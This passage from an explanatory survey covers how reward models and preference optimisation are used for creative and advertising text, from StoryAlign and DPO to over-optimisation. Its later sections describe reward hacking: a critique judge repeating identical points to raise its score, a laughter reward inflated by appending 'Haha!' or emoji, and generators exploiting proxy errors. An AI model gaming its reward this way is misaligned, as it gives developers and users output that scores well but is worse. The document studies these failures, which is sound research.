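Existing stories can also teach a reward model what good writing looks like. The obvious method, which requires no votes, is to pair each human story with a machine-written one for the same prompt and label the human story as the winner. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StoryAlign*, and the resulting reward model picked the best of four stories less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

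Their explanation is that human and machine prose differ so much on the surface that a model can tell them apart without learning anything about quality. The make-up of their benchmark, StoryRMB, suggests that the model did not learn even to do that reliably. It has 1,133 groups, each with one best story and three lesser ones for the same premise. The best story is human-written in 509 groups, and all the other stories are machine-written. A program that could only recognise human writing would get all 509 right and a quarter of the other 624 by chance, for a total of 59 per cent. The failed model must have learned something narrower, perhaps quirks of the websites and generators in its training data.

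Xia and colleagues then built pairs in which the two texts were harder to tell apart by their surface:

- **Two human stories.** They took stories of the same genre, or from the same author's column, on Douban, a Chinese website. GPT-4o wrote a premise that could have led to both, and the story with more readers won. This gave about 6,000 pairs.
- **A human story and its rewrite.** A language model changed one aspect of the story, such as its ending or tone, and the original won. This gave about 30,000 pairs.
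- **Two machine continuations.** One language model could see how the human author had continued the story and another could not. The version with access to the original won. This gave about 10,000 pairs.

For the neighbours' story, the last method would give one model the scene with the cushion and have the other invent its own. Both endings would sound like machine prose, so a reward model would have to predict the label from some other difference between them.

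About half of the nearly 94,000 training pairs came from other methods. For those pairs, either a language model chose between two machine-written stories, or a larger model's story was automatically ranked above a smaller model's.

The labels rest on some doubtful assumptions. LitBench corrected its vote totals for posting time, but Xia and colleagues describe no similar correction for readership and only removed pairs with very few readers. A catchy title could therefore determine which story in a pair is labelled better. They describe the rewrites as deliberately flawed, yet several of their sample instructions ask for improvements, such as consistent motives or more poetic prose. In those cases, the label is correct only if the machine's revision made the human story worse. The researchers checked this assumption, and the one behind the paired continuations, on only 20 samples each.

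The resulting reward models, called StoryReward, did much better than the first attempt:

| System | Best story chosen |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Reward model trained on professional edits | 24.0% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 56.8% |
| Grok 3 as judge | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 61.4% |
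| StoryReward, built on Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 75.0% |

The better StoryReward model beat GPT-4o by 15 points in groups where the best story stood out for creativity, but by less than one point in groups where it stood out for fluency. The edit-trained model in the table, by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, had almost always picked the human text on Synthetic Mirror, but it did no better than chance on StoryRMB. It was trained on single paragraphs, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words.

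To measure what each kind of pair contributed, the researchers replaced one kind at a time with pairs in which a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller model's. Accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent to 69.9 after replacing the rewrites, 72.8 after replacing the guided continuations and 73.9 after replacing the pairs based on readership. Each kind added roughly 0.2 points per thousand pairs, but there were far fewer readership pairs, so their total contribution was the smallest.

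### A bias towards machine-written stories

Existing reward models did much worse on StoryRMB when a human had written the best story. One widely used automatic scoring method picked the best story in 94 per cent of groups containing only machine-written stories, but in 54 per cent of groups that included a human-written one. Training a generator on such scores could reward it for moving further from the writing people prefer.

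The labels may exaggerate this gap. In the machine-only groups, four language models ranked the stories before people checked the ranking, or replaced it when the models disagreed strongly. This gave automatic judges an advantage. In the other groups, the researchers presumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 groups in which the annotators were unsure, which left no group where a machine's story ranked above a person's. A reward model biased towards human writing would do well on these groups.

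StoryReward may have that bias. It lagged on the machine-only groups, and the stories it chose varied more in sentence length than the labelled winners, scoring about 12 per cent higher on the researchers' measure. Such variation is typical of human prose, so the model may be using it as a shortcut.

A further test is more reassuring because it included no human stories for StoryReward to recognise. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward's choice ranked below another reward model's choice in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. StoryReward's training on human stories was therefore of some use in judging machine-written ones.

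### Human text as a live baseline

An online shop can test a generator directly against human work, because its products already have titles that people wrote. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, built such a system for advertisements on an Alibaba shopping platform. If y is a generated title and h the human title for the same product, training aims to maximise the average of

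ctr(y) − ctr(h),

where ctr, the click-through rate, is the number of clicks divided by the number of views.

Subtracting the human title's click rate from the generated title's matters because some products attract more clicks than others whatever their titles. Suppose a generated title for a kettle gets a click rate of 3 per cent and the human title gets 4 per cent, while a generated title for a drill bit gets 1 per cent and the human title gets 0.8 per cent. The generated kettle title gets more clicks than the generated drill bit title, but it does 1 percentage point worse than its human version, while the drill bit title does 0.2 points better. Both versions run during the same weeks, so a holiday or a sale affects them equally.

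The system also uses existing advertisements as examples. From a collection of titles that experts wrote or that attracted many clicks, it finds the five most relevant to each product and imitates the style of each one. Chen and colleagues produced a million titles for 200,000 products this way and showed them to shoppers for two weeks. Whenever a generated title got a higher click rate than the human-written one, the two became a preference pair, with the generated title as the winner.

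The researchers gave some pairs more weight than others. They divided each title's gain by the largest gain for the same product, multiplied the result by 2.5, and halved it if a parallel test did not give the same order. A product's best title had a weight of 2.5 if the parallel test confirmed the order. A title with half that gain and no confirmation had a weight of 0.625.

They then compared several ways of writing titles for a million new products:

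| Method | Beat the human title | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the most relevant example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the most-clicked winners | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Preference optimisation on unweighted pairs | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Preference optimisation on weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Imitation made the generator's titles almost as good as human titles, and training on shoppers' reactions made them better than the human ones. A good example shows what worked for one product, but the same style may not suit another. Across the platform's full traffic since late 2024, the system has raised click rates by 1.11 per cent and advertising revenue per thousand views by 1.02 per cent compared with human titles.

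Every training pair ranked a machine-written title above a seller's title, the reverse of the direct contrast that failed in StoryAlign. The generator could have learned only to avoid the surface features of sellers' titles. That might be a real improvement, because many of those titles were stuffed with keywords and hard to read. The test on new products also guards against useless shortcuts, because the generated titles had to get clicks from shoppers. But beating a keyword-stuffed title is much easier than beating a passage by a trained writer, so it is a less impressive result.

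### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of works for comparison can decide the result before any measurement. In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura imagines a program that fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with random black and white dots. The program compares each grid with a random picture from the web, reduced to black and white, and starts again unless the two nearly match. As the permitted difference shrinks towards zero, the images it keeps become copies of pictures on the web.

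This program still gets the highest possible rating for novelty on Ritchie's criteria. It was built without examples, so its inspiring set is empty and contains nothing it could have copied. Ventura concludes that meeting the criteria is not enough to make a system creative and suggests adding a measure of efficiency, because the program would take an absurdly long time to produce one picture. Counting the pictures on the web as comparable works would also lower the program's rating, because its novelty would fall to almost nothing.

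The right set of works for comparison depends on the question. Ritchie borrows the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their maker and ideas that are new to the whole culture. To find out whether a generator has gone beyond its training, a developer should compare its stories with the training data. A magazine editor cares more about what subscribers have already read. The cushion story might be unlike every other answer to its prompt and still seem familiar to someone who watches hospital dramas.

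The works chosen as examples or for comparison also set the standard of quality. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon selected their 50 authors with five doctoral students of English literature, and about two-thirds of those authors had won a major prize, so a model that learns from them partly learns what prize juries like. The advertising system instead learns from titles that shoppers clicked. JAPE's riddles were fairly funny on average, but less so than the jokes in published children's books, which an editor had presumably already sorted. The same riddles might have seemed funnier than jokes that children make up in the playground.

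## Using a reward model to improve the output

A reward model can score the cushion story above the rocking-chair story, but it can't write either one, so a developer still needs a way to use its scores to get better stories. The simplest way is to leave the generator unchanged and discard the attempts that score lower. Other methods change the generator's parameters so that more of its first attempts are good.

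### Choosing the best of n

In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n candidates for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one in twenty of a generator's answers to the neighbours prompt is as good as the cushion story. The chance of getting at least one such story is 5 per cent with one attempt, 64 per cent with 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 96 per cent with 64. The reward model must then give such a story the highest score. If the generator never writes anything like the cushion story, more attempts won't help.

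Chakrabarty and colleagues used this kind of selection to produce the revisions that nine professional writers ranked. For each draft, a fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions by listing the weak phrases, rewriting them and inserting the new wording. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below the draft. Choosing the highest-scoring revision instead of a random one improved the average rank three times as much as replacing the draft with a random revision, so selection mattered more than editing. The random revision had also passed the filter, so the comparison probably understates the effect of selection.

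A system built on selection also did well in a joke-writing contest. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, asked entrants in 2026 for jokes that included given words or responded to a news headline, in English, Spanish and Chinese. People then compared the entries in pairs. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that language models can now write plenty of plausible jokes, and that the hard part is finding the one an audience will like. Their system worked in three steps:

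1. Three language models listed associations with the topic, developed them and combined them into 50 jokes for each task.
2. A program discarded jokes that broke the domain rules (required words and length limits) and kept one joke from each group of near-duplicates.
3. A preference model compared the remaining jokes in pairs, and the system submitted the overall winner.

To build the preference model, Tikhonov and Ivanov had a language model describe how the jokes in each training pair differed. They reduced several thousand descriptions to 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. For a new pair, a language model decides which joke shows more of each feature, and a regression turns those answers into a prediction. They compared this with two simpler methods, and these are the percentages of human choices that each predicted:

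| Source of the pairs | Comparing two jokes by feature | Scoring each joke separately | Asking a language model which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Reddit | 83 | 63 | 41 |
| Recruited assessors | 64 | 58 | 32 |
| Humor Arena, a joke-comparison website | 77 | 45 | 37 |

The last column is odd because guessing would give 50 per cent. If the language model always chose a winner, reversing its answers for the assessors' pairs would give 68 per cent, better than the feature method. Either the test counted undecided answers as errors, or the model usually chose the jokes that people liked less.

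The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adapt the preference model to the contest's audience, but they couldn't use votes from the trial round, so they used about 2,500 comparisons from Humor Arena. This was risky because preferences did not transfer well between audiences. A model trained on Reddit votes correctly predicted the preferred joke in only 51 per cent of the Humor Arena pairs. The contest results don't show how much selection helped. Measuring that would require a second entry that picked at random from the same 50 jokes.

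### Rewards with a penalty for drifting

Best-of-n has to pay for n stories every time someone wants one. Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost into training, by making the generator itself more likely to write high-scoring stories. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual goal, which is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

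Here x is a prompt, y an output, r the reward model's score, π the generator in training and π_ref a copy of it from before this training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over π's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

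Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is that a reward model is accurate only on texts like those it learned from. A model trained on Reddit stories might give a high score to a page that repeats "she laughed through her tears" forty times, because no such page was in its training pairs. The penalty grows as the generator moves towards text that its earlier version would almost never have written. The second reason is that, without the penalty, the generator could end up giving the same few high-scoring answers every time.

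The goal has an exact solution. The best generator multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a generator can write only two stories, the rocking chair 90 per cent of the time and the cushion 10 per cent, and the reward model scores them 0.4 and 1.2. With β at 1, the cushion's share rises to 20 per cent. With β at 0.2 it rises to 86 per cent, and with β at 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, at which point the rocking chair has almost disappeared. A story that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

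Best-of-n also causes drift, because the stories readers receive no longer follow the generator's original probabilities. Researchers usually calculate this drift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 2.05 for 20 candidates and 3.17 for 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true drift can be very different. For instance, if a generator writes the same story every time, choosing among 64 copies changes nothing, so the true drift is zero.

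*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a way to control the drift. The method picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the top one. If two candidates score 1.2 and 0.4, it picks the first 69 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at λ = 0.2. As n grows, the results approach the exact solution above, with λ in place of β, and the remaining difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A developer can therefore get close to the result of penalised training without any training, but the model has to write many candidates for each request.

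### Training directly on the pairs

Reinforcement learning requires a reward model and a generator that keeps writing new text throughout training. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In other words, any generator implies a set of rewards for which it would be the best possible generator. Z(x) is too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both stories in a preference pair and cancels out of the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting the implied rewards into it gives a loss that applies directly to the generator:

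−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))),

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the cushion story 20 times as likely as before and the rocking-chair story a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.6, σ gives 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. A factor of 20 is a smaller change than it seems, because raising the probability of every token in a 300-token story by 1 per cent is enough to produce it.

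Each training step makes winners more likely and losers less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the generator still ranks wrongly. Without these weights, the generator's text could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled sentiment better than standard reinforcement learning and did as well or better at summaries and short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

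The main limitation of direct preference optimization is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Ideally, these come from the generator's own earlier output. Reddit users wrote the LitBench stories, so a developer using them would first fine-tune the generator on the winning stories, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend in such cases. Even then, the pairs contain no reactions to faults that the generator develops during training. Reinforcement learning can address such faults because the reward model scores new attempts throughout training.

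### Accurate judges can be slow teachers

A reward model can rank stories correctly and still give a generator very little to learn from. Suppose a generator's four attempts are all about lonely widows, and the reward model scores them 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39. It would give the cushion story 1.2, but the generator hardly ever writes one like it, so the large difference in scores almost never affects training.

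*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slower when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the limit ten times longer. The paper also proves, in a simplified setting where every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator far more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly. Training speed also depends on the generator, because the same reward model may give widely varying scores to one generator's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

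Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy spread the scores further apart. Accuracy still matters, since an inaccurate reward model may train the generator to produce output that people don't like. But a benchmark such as LitBench measures only how often a model orders two stories correctly, so its results can't show which reward model would be best for training a generator.

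A fairly inaccurate judge may also be good enough to improve a story generator. In *Rewarding Creativity*, researchers at Alibaba trained a judge on more than 4,000 story pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. The pairs were difficult to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown each pair in both orders, agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400, or roughly a third, while random guessing would have done so on a quarter. The researchers used those 1,400 pairs to teach the judge to explain its choices and the rest for reinforcement learning, in which a confident mistake counted three times as much as a confident correct answer. The trained judge agreed with people 68 per cent of the time. The researchers then used it to train a story generator with 72 billion parameters, whose stories beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's on overall quality.

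### Scoring by tournament

One way to guarantee some spread in the scores is to make the candidates compete. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used this method to train a generator of research ideas. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of G candidates and a judge compares every pair. A candidate's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

r = wins / (G − 1).

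The system then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the normalised advantage. With four candidates and a clear order, the numbers are:

| Candidate | Wins | Reward | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

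Training makes A and B more likely, A about three times as strongly as B, and makes C and D less likely. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D, then A, B and C tie with two wins each. Each of them gets an advantage of 0.58, and D gets −1.73.

The average reward is always 0.5, even if all four candidates are dreadful. Because the rewards are relative, they can still favor the better candidates when a fixed rubric would no longer separate them, for example once every limerick in a group ends with a twist. But they can't show whether the generator is improving over time, so the developer has to test it separately against an earlier version or other people's work. Tournaments also need many comparisons. Tong and colleagues' generator wrote eight ideas per prompt, which takes 28 comparisons, or 112,000 for one pass through their 4,000 training prompts.

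### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citation counts. They started with 2.1 million preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. The more-cited paper counted as the winner if it led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A lead of eight was therefore enough for a paper with 20 citations but not for one with 30. These rules left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

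The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one paper. In reinforcement learning, it earned 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The best version, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7 per cent of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6 per cent. An answer counted only if it was correct with the papers in both orders, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The test was made easier by using pairs with larger citation gaps than in training, of at least 32 citations and at least half of the more-cited paper's total.

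The judge also worked on material unlike its training pairs:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, later than any training paper | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, by citations | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The result for 2025 papers is the most useful, because a judge of new ideas has to predict reactions that haven't happened yet. It also held for papers released after the base model, which the model could not have seen in pre-training. The review-score test gave a better result but was very easy, because Tong and colleagues kept only papers near the top and bottom of each year's ratings, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale.

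Citations also depend on who wrote a paper, so the researchers tested the judge on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned more than which authors or topics are popular.

A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, then ran the tournaments. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on whether the trained or the original generator's idea would attract more citations. The trained generator won for 81.5 per cent of 200 papers, and for 83.0 per cent of another 200 published after the training papers.

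Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When the researchers ran the same tournaments with an untrained judge, the resulting generator still won 73.0 per cent of the time on the first set and 70.5 per cent on later papers. An even contest would give 50 per cent, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5 points, and added 12.5 points on the later papers.

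The evaluation also depended entirely on language models. The three that voted were fairly good at predicting citations for real papers, with 84.4 per cent accuracy as a panel, but those papers' abstracts described finished work. The invented abstracts could describe results that the experiments would not produce, and nobody ran the experiments. The panel also used the same instructions as the judge in the tournaments, so the generator may have learned to write abstracts that language models choose when given those instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can learn to predict citations, but much weaker evidence that training on its choices leads to better research.

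### Testing on people

Meta's AdLlama used a much less accurate reward model but had a much better test. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama as a model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types in some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

The training data came from an older tool that let advertisers try several human-written texts for one advertisement. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in click rate was probably due to the text. Jiang and colleagues kept texts with at least 2,000 views and built about 7 million pairs from them. They also tried training a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts.

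The reward model trained on the pairs was right on only about 57 per cent of new pairs. Reinforcement learning then maximised the reward model's score minus the usual penalty for drift and a second penalty for length, because the generator tended to write overly long texts. After a certain point, the score kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and a small set of human judgments to choose a version from earlier in training.

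For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click rate, about 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the effect is probably real but could be small. A comparison that did not adjust for differences between advertisers gave a larger increase, from 3.04 to 3.44 per cent.

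Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, though no more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But some of the higher click rate may come from the number of texts rather than their quality, because Meta's system favours the variations that perform best and had more to choose from. Clicks are also poor evidence of quality, but they are the reactions of real people, which the test of research ideas lacked.

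A reward model that is right 57 per cent of the time would be nearly useless for choosing between two particular advertisements. In training, its errors can partly cancel out over many texts, as long as they don't consistently reward the same fault. The bias towards long texts was consistent, so it needed a separate penalty.

### Ranking first, then testing live

Developers can also use a weak judge to choose what to test and leave the final decision to the audience. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) report how Meta did this for promotional messages. They trained a ranker on past tests that had randomly assigned texts to recipients, and they did not change the generator's parameters. The generator wrote five alternatives to each human-written text, and the ranker ordered them. A language model then described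 what the better ones had in common, and the generator used that description to write five more. The ranker then ordered all ten. After many such runs, people reviewed the best candidates before they went into a live test.

In the live test, every text went to an equal share of the first batch of recipients. In later batches, each text's share matched the probability that it was the best, given the results so far. This method, called Thompson sampling, sends fewer weak texts. In a simulation with 100,000 recipients, it cut the loss from sending weaker texts by about 65 per cent compared with equal shares, although both methods found a winner.

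The largest test was an email to 5.1 million people, with 10 human texts and 40 from the generator. The six most successful texts all came from the generator, and the best had a 45.1 per cent higher open rate than the best human text. In two smaller tests, a phone notification and another email, the best generated text beat the best human text by 46.7 and 36.2 per cent. With millions of recipients, chance probably explains little of such large gaps. However, the generator had four times as many attempts as the human writers in the largest test, and it started from their texts.

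The ranker was a poor guide to the winner. Its favourite text finished 43rd out of 50, and the text that won was 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because the ranker only has to get some good texts into the live test. They point out that its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one. That is less impressive next to what a random choice would find on average:

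| Texts taken from the top of the ranking | Winners included (out of 6) | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

A random choice of 30 texts would include at least five of the six winners about one time in five. This comparison slightly understates the ranker's ability, because the ranker had already eliminated weaker candidates before the live test. But the live test included no texts that the generator wrote without the ranker's help, so it can't show how much the ranker contributed.

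The best evidence that the ranker helped comes from a check in which Lee and colleagues used one ranker to guide the revisions and another, trained on different tests, to score them. One round of revision raised the second ranker's score by 0.36 over the first attempts. The gain fell to 0.22 after two rounds and 0.16 after three, although the first ranker's score had barely changed. The later revisions had started to fit the first ranker's errors, so the researchers used a single round for the real messages.

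A judge can be less accurate if it only shortlists texts for a live test with readers. Xia and colleagues considered GPT-4o far from usable because it picked the best of four stories only 66.3 per cent of the time. That view is reasonable if the judge makes the final choice, but if readers make it, the judge only needs to keep the best story on the shortlist. The live test can't recover a text that the generator never wrote or the ranker excluded, and it needs reactions that arrive quickly. Email opens arrive quickly, but citations can take years, so a live test of Tong and colleagues' research ideas would be very slow.

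## When a higher score does not mean a better work

When developers train a system on a reward model's scores, the scores may not match the audience's reactions, and the reactions may not match the quality of the work. A live test with readers can correct the first problem but not the second, because readers may themselves choose badly, for example by clicking on an advertisement that makes a false claim. More votes also help only with the first problem, because they teach the reward model to predict reactions more accurately without making those reactions a better guide to quality.

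### Over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a developer wants. Over-optimisation is raising a proxy's score past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some disappointment is unavoidable, because choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose readers' liking for a story is X and the reward model's score is X plus an unrelated error Z, with both normally distributed around zero. Among stories with a score of s, the average liking is

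s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If a story's score is the sum of how much readers like it and a random error, and the two vary equally, a story that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. The score is too high, but a higher score still means a better story on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that errors of this kind could never make the true value fall, yet it did fall in their experiments. A likely reason is that a reward model's errors grow as the generator's output becomes less like the texts the reward model learned from.

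Measuring the fall takes more judgments than people can affordably give, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better text in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a generator against each of these proxies, and compared the proxy's score with the gold score along the way. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original generator, the gold score followed

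- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β how fast the improvement fades. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n selection reaches its highest gold score, 1, at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 candidates. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates, the entire gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

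Larger reward models and more preference data both led to better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger generator gained less from the training than a smaller one but over-optimised about as much. The usual penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training early.

### What researchers have learned since 2022

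Over-optimisation also occurs when generators are trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits these generators, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A correction for length changed the balance between divergence and win rate, but it didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

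Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the developer is wasting data, and if it is well above, the generator starts to exploit the proxy's errors. Further improvement also takes far more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles log M, so the generator can safely move twice as far, but the formula gives a gain only 41 per cent larger.

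The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M reached 99.0 per cent, so the results are stronger evidence of slow growth in gains than of this exact curve. The pattern still held, with a slightly weaker fit, when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

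Neither set of experiments shows where the peak would be for human readers. A gold model may share some of the proxy's errors because it also learned from preference data, and people could tire of a generator's repeated patterns well before the gold score starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted texts from a generator without training it. In practice, a developer has to find the peak by showing readers output from several stages of training. Meta's team did something similar when it chose an earlier version of AdLlama.

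A more detailed score can also be exploited. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained a model judge to write critiques and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. At first, the reward counted only how many of the human points the judge covered, and the judge wrote far too many critiques. The researchers then penalised irrelevant points as well. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical critiques, which raised its reward for critiques while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers responded by having the scorer check for repetition first, but a fix like this stops only one exploit, and only after someone has noticed it.

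### A simulated audience that laughs too easily

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) looked for such exploits while training a model to be funny in ordinary conversation. The model worked on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, with a second model that sometimes joked, complained or teased. Its instructions were only to give a natural reply, not necessarily a funny one.

A third model acted as the audience by predicting what the other participant would say next in the conversation. The reward depended on the probability that this response would begin with laughter. Larson then added "Haha!" to the end of the trained model's turn in 500 conversations. The natural logarithm of the predicted probability of laughter rose by an average of 6.36, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 580. At that rate, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a laugh would become about 1 in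 170, although the joke is the same. Adding "Okay." made almost no difference.

To address this, Larson deleted laughter from the copy of the conversation given to the audience model. Both speakers' laughter had to be removed, because the partner's laughter also raised the score. After that, "lol", "hahaha" and six similar additions had almost no effect. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were missing from the deletion list and still raised the score by 4.4 to 5.6 nats. Larson found these weaknesses by testing. The trained model had not learned to exploit them, since it made no strategic use of the emoji or "xD" in roughly 150,000 turns.

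Another proposed reward measured surprise more directly. Software predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then converted both predictions and the actual reply into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. Twelve of 50 witty replies passed, but so did 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled. A fluency check distinguished every shuffled reply from the real ones, but the combined test also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so Larson dropped it.

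Human ratings from elsewhere did not solve the problem either. Larson trained a scorer on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, and it learned to rank new captions. But in conversation, its rankings tended to be the opposite of the audience model's predictions of laughter, and Larson left it out of the training too.

In the final training run, the average combined score rose from 0.652 to 0.742. Roughly two-thirds of that gain came from a drop in the number of conversations scoring zero, from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. A single reply containing stray Chinese characters or text between asterisks could reduce a conversation's score to zero. The part of the score that measured predicted laughter rose by 0.0092, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015. Two repeats of the test gave 0.0148 and 0.0086. On this scale, 0.0092 is about 0.17 nats, which makes laughter roughly 18 per cent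 more likely. Before the fix, a single "Haha!" would have added more than thirty times as much. No human audience rated the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model became funnier.

### Sycophancy and the thumbs-up button

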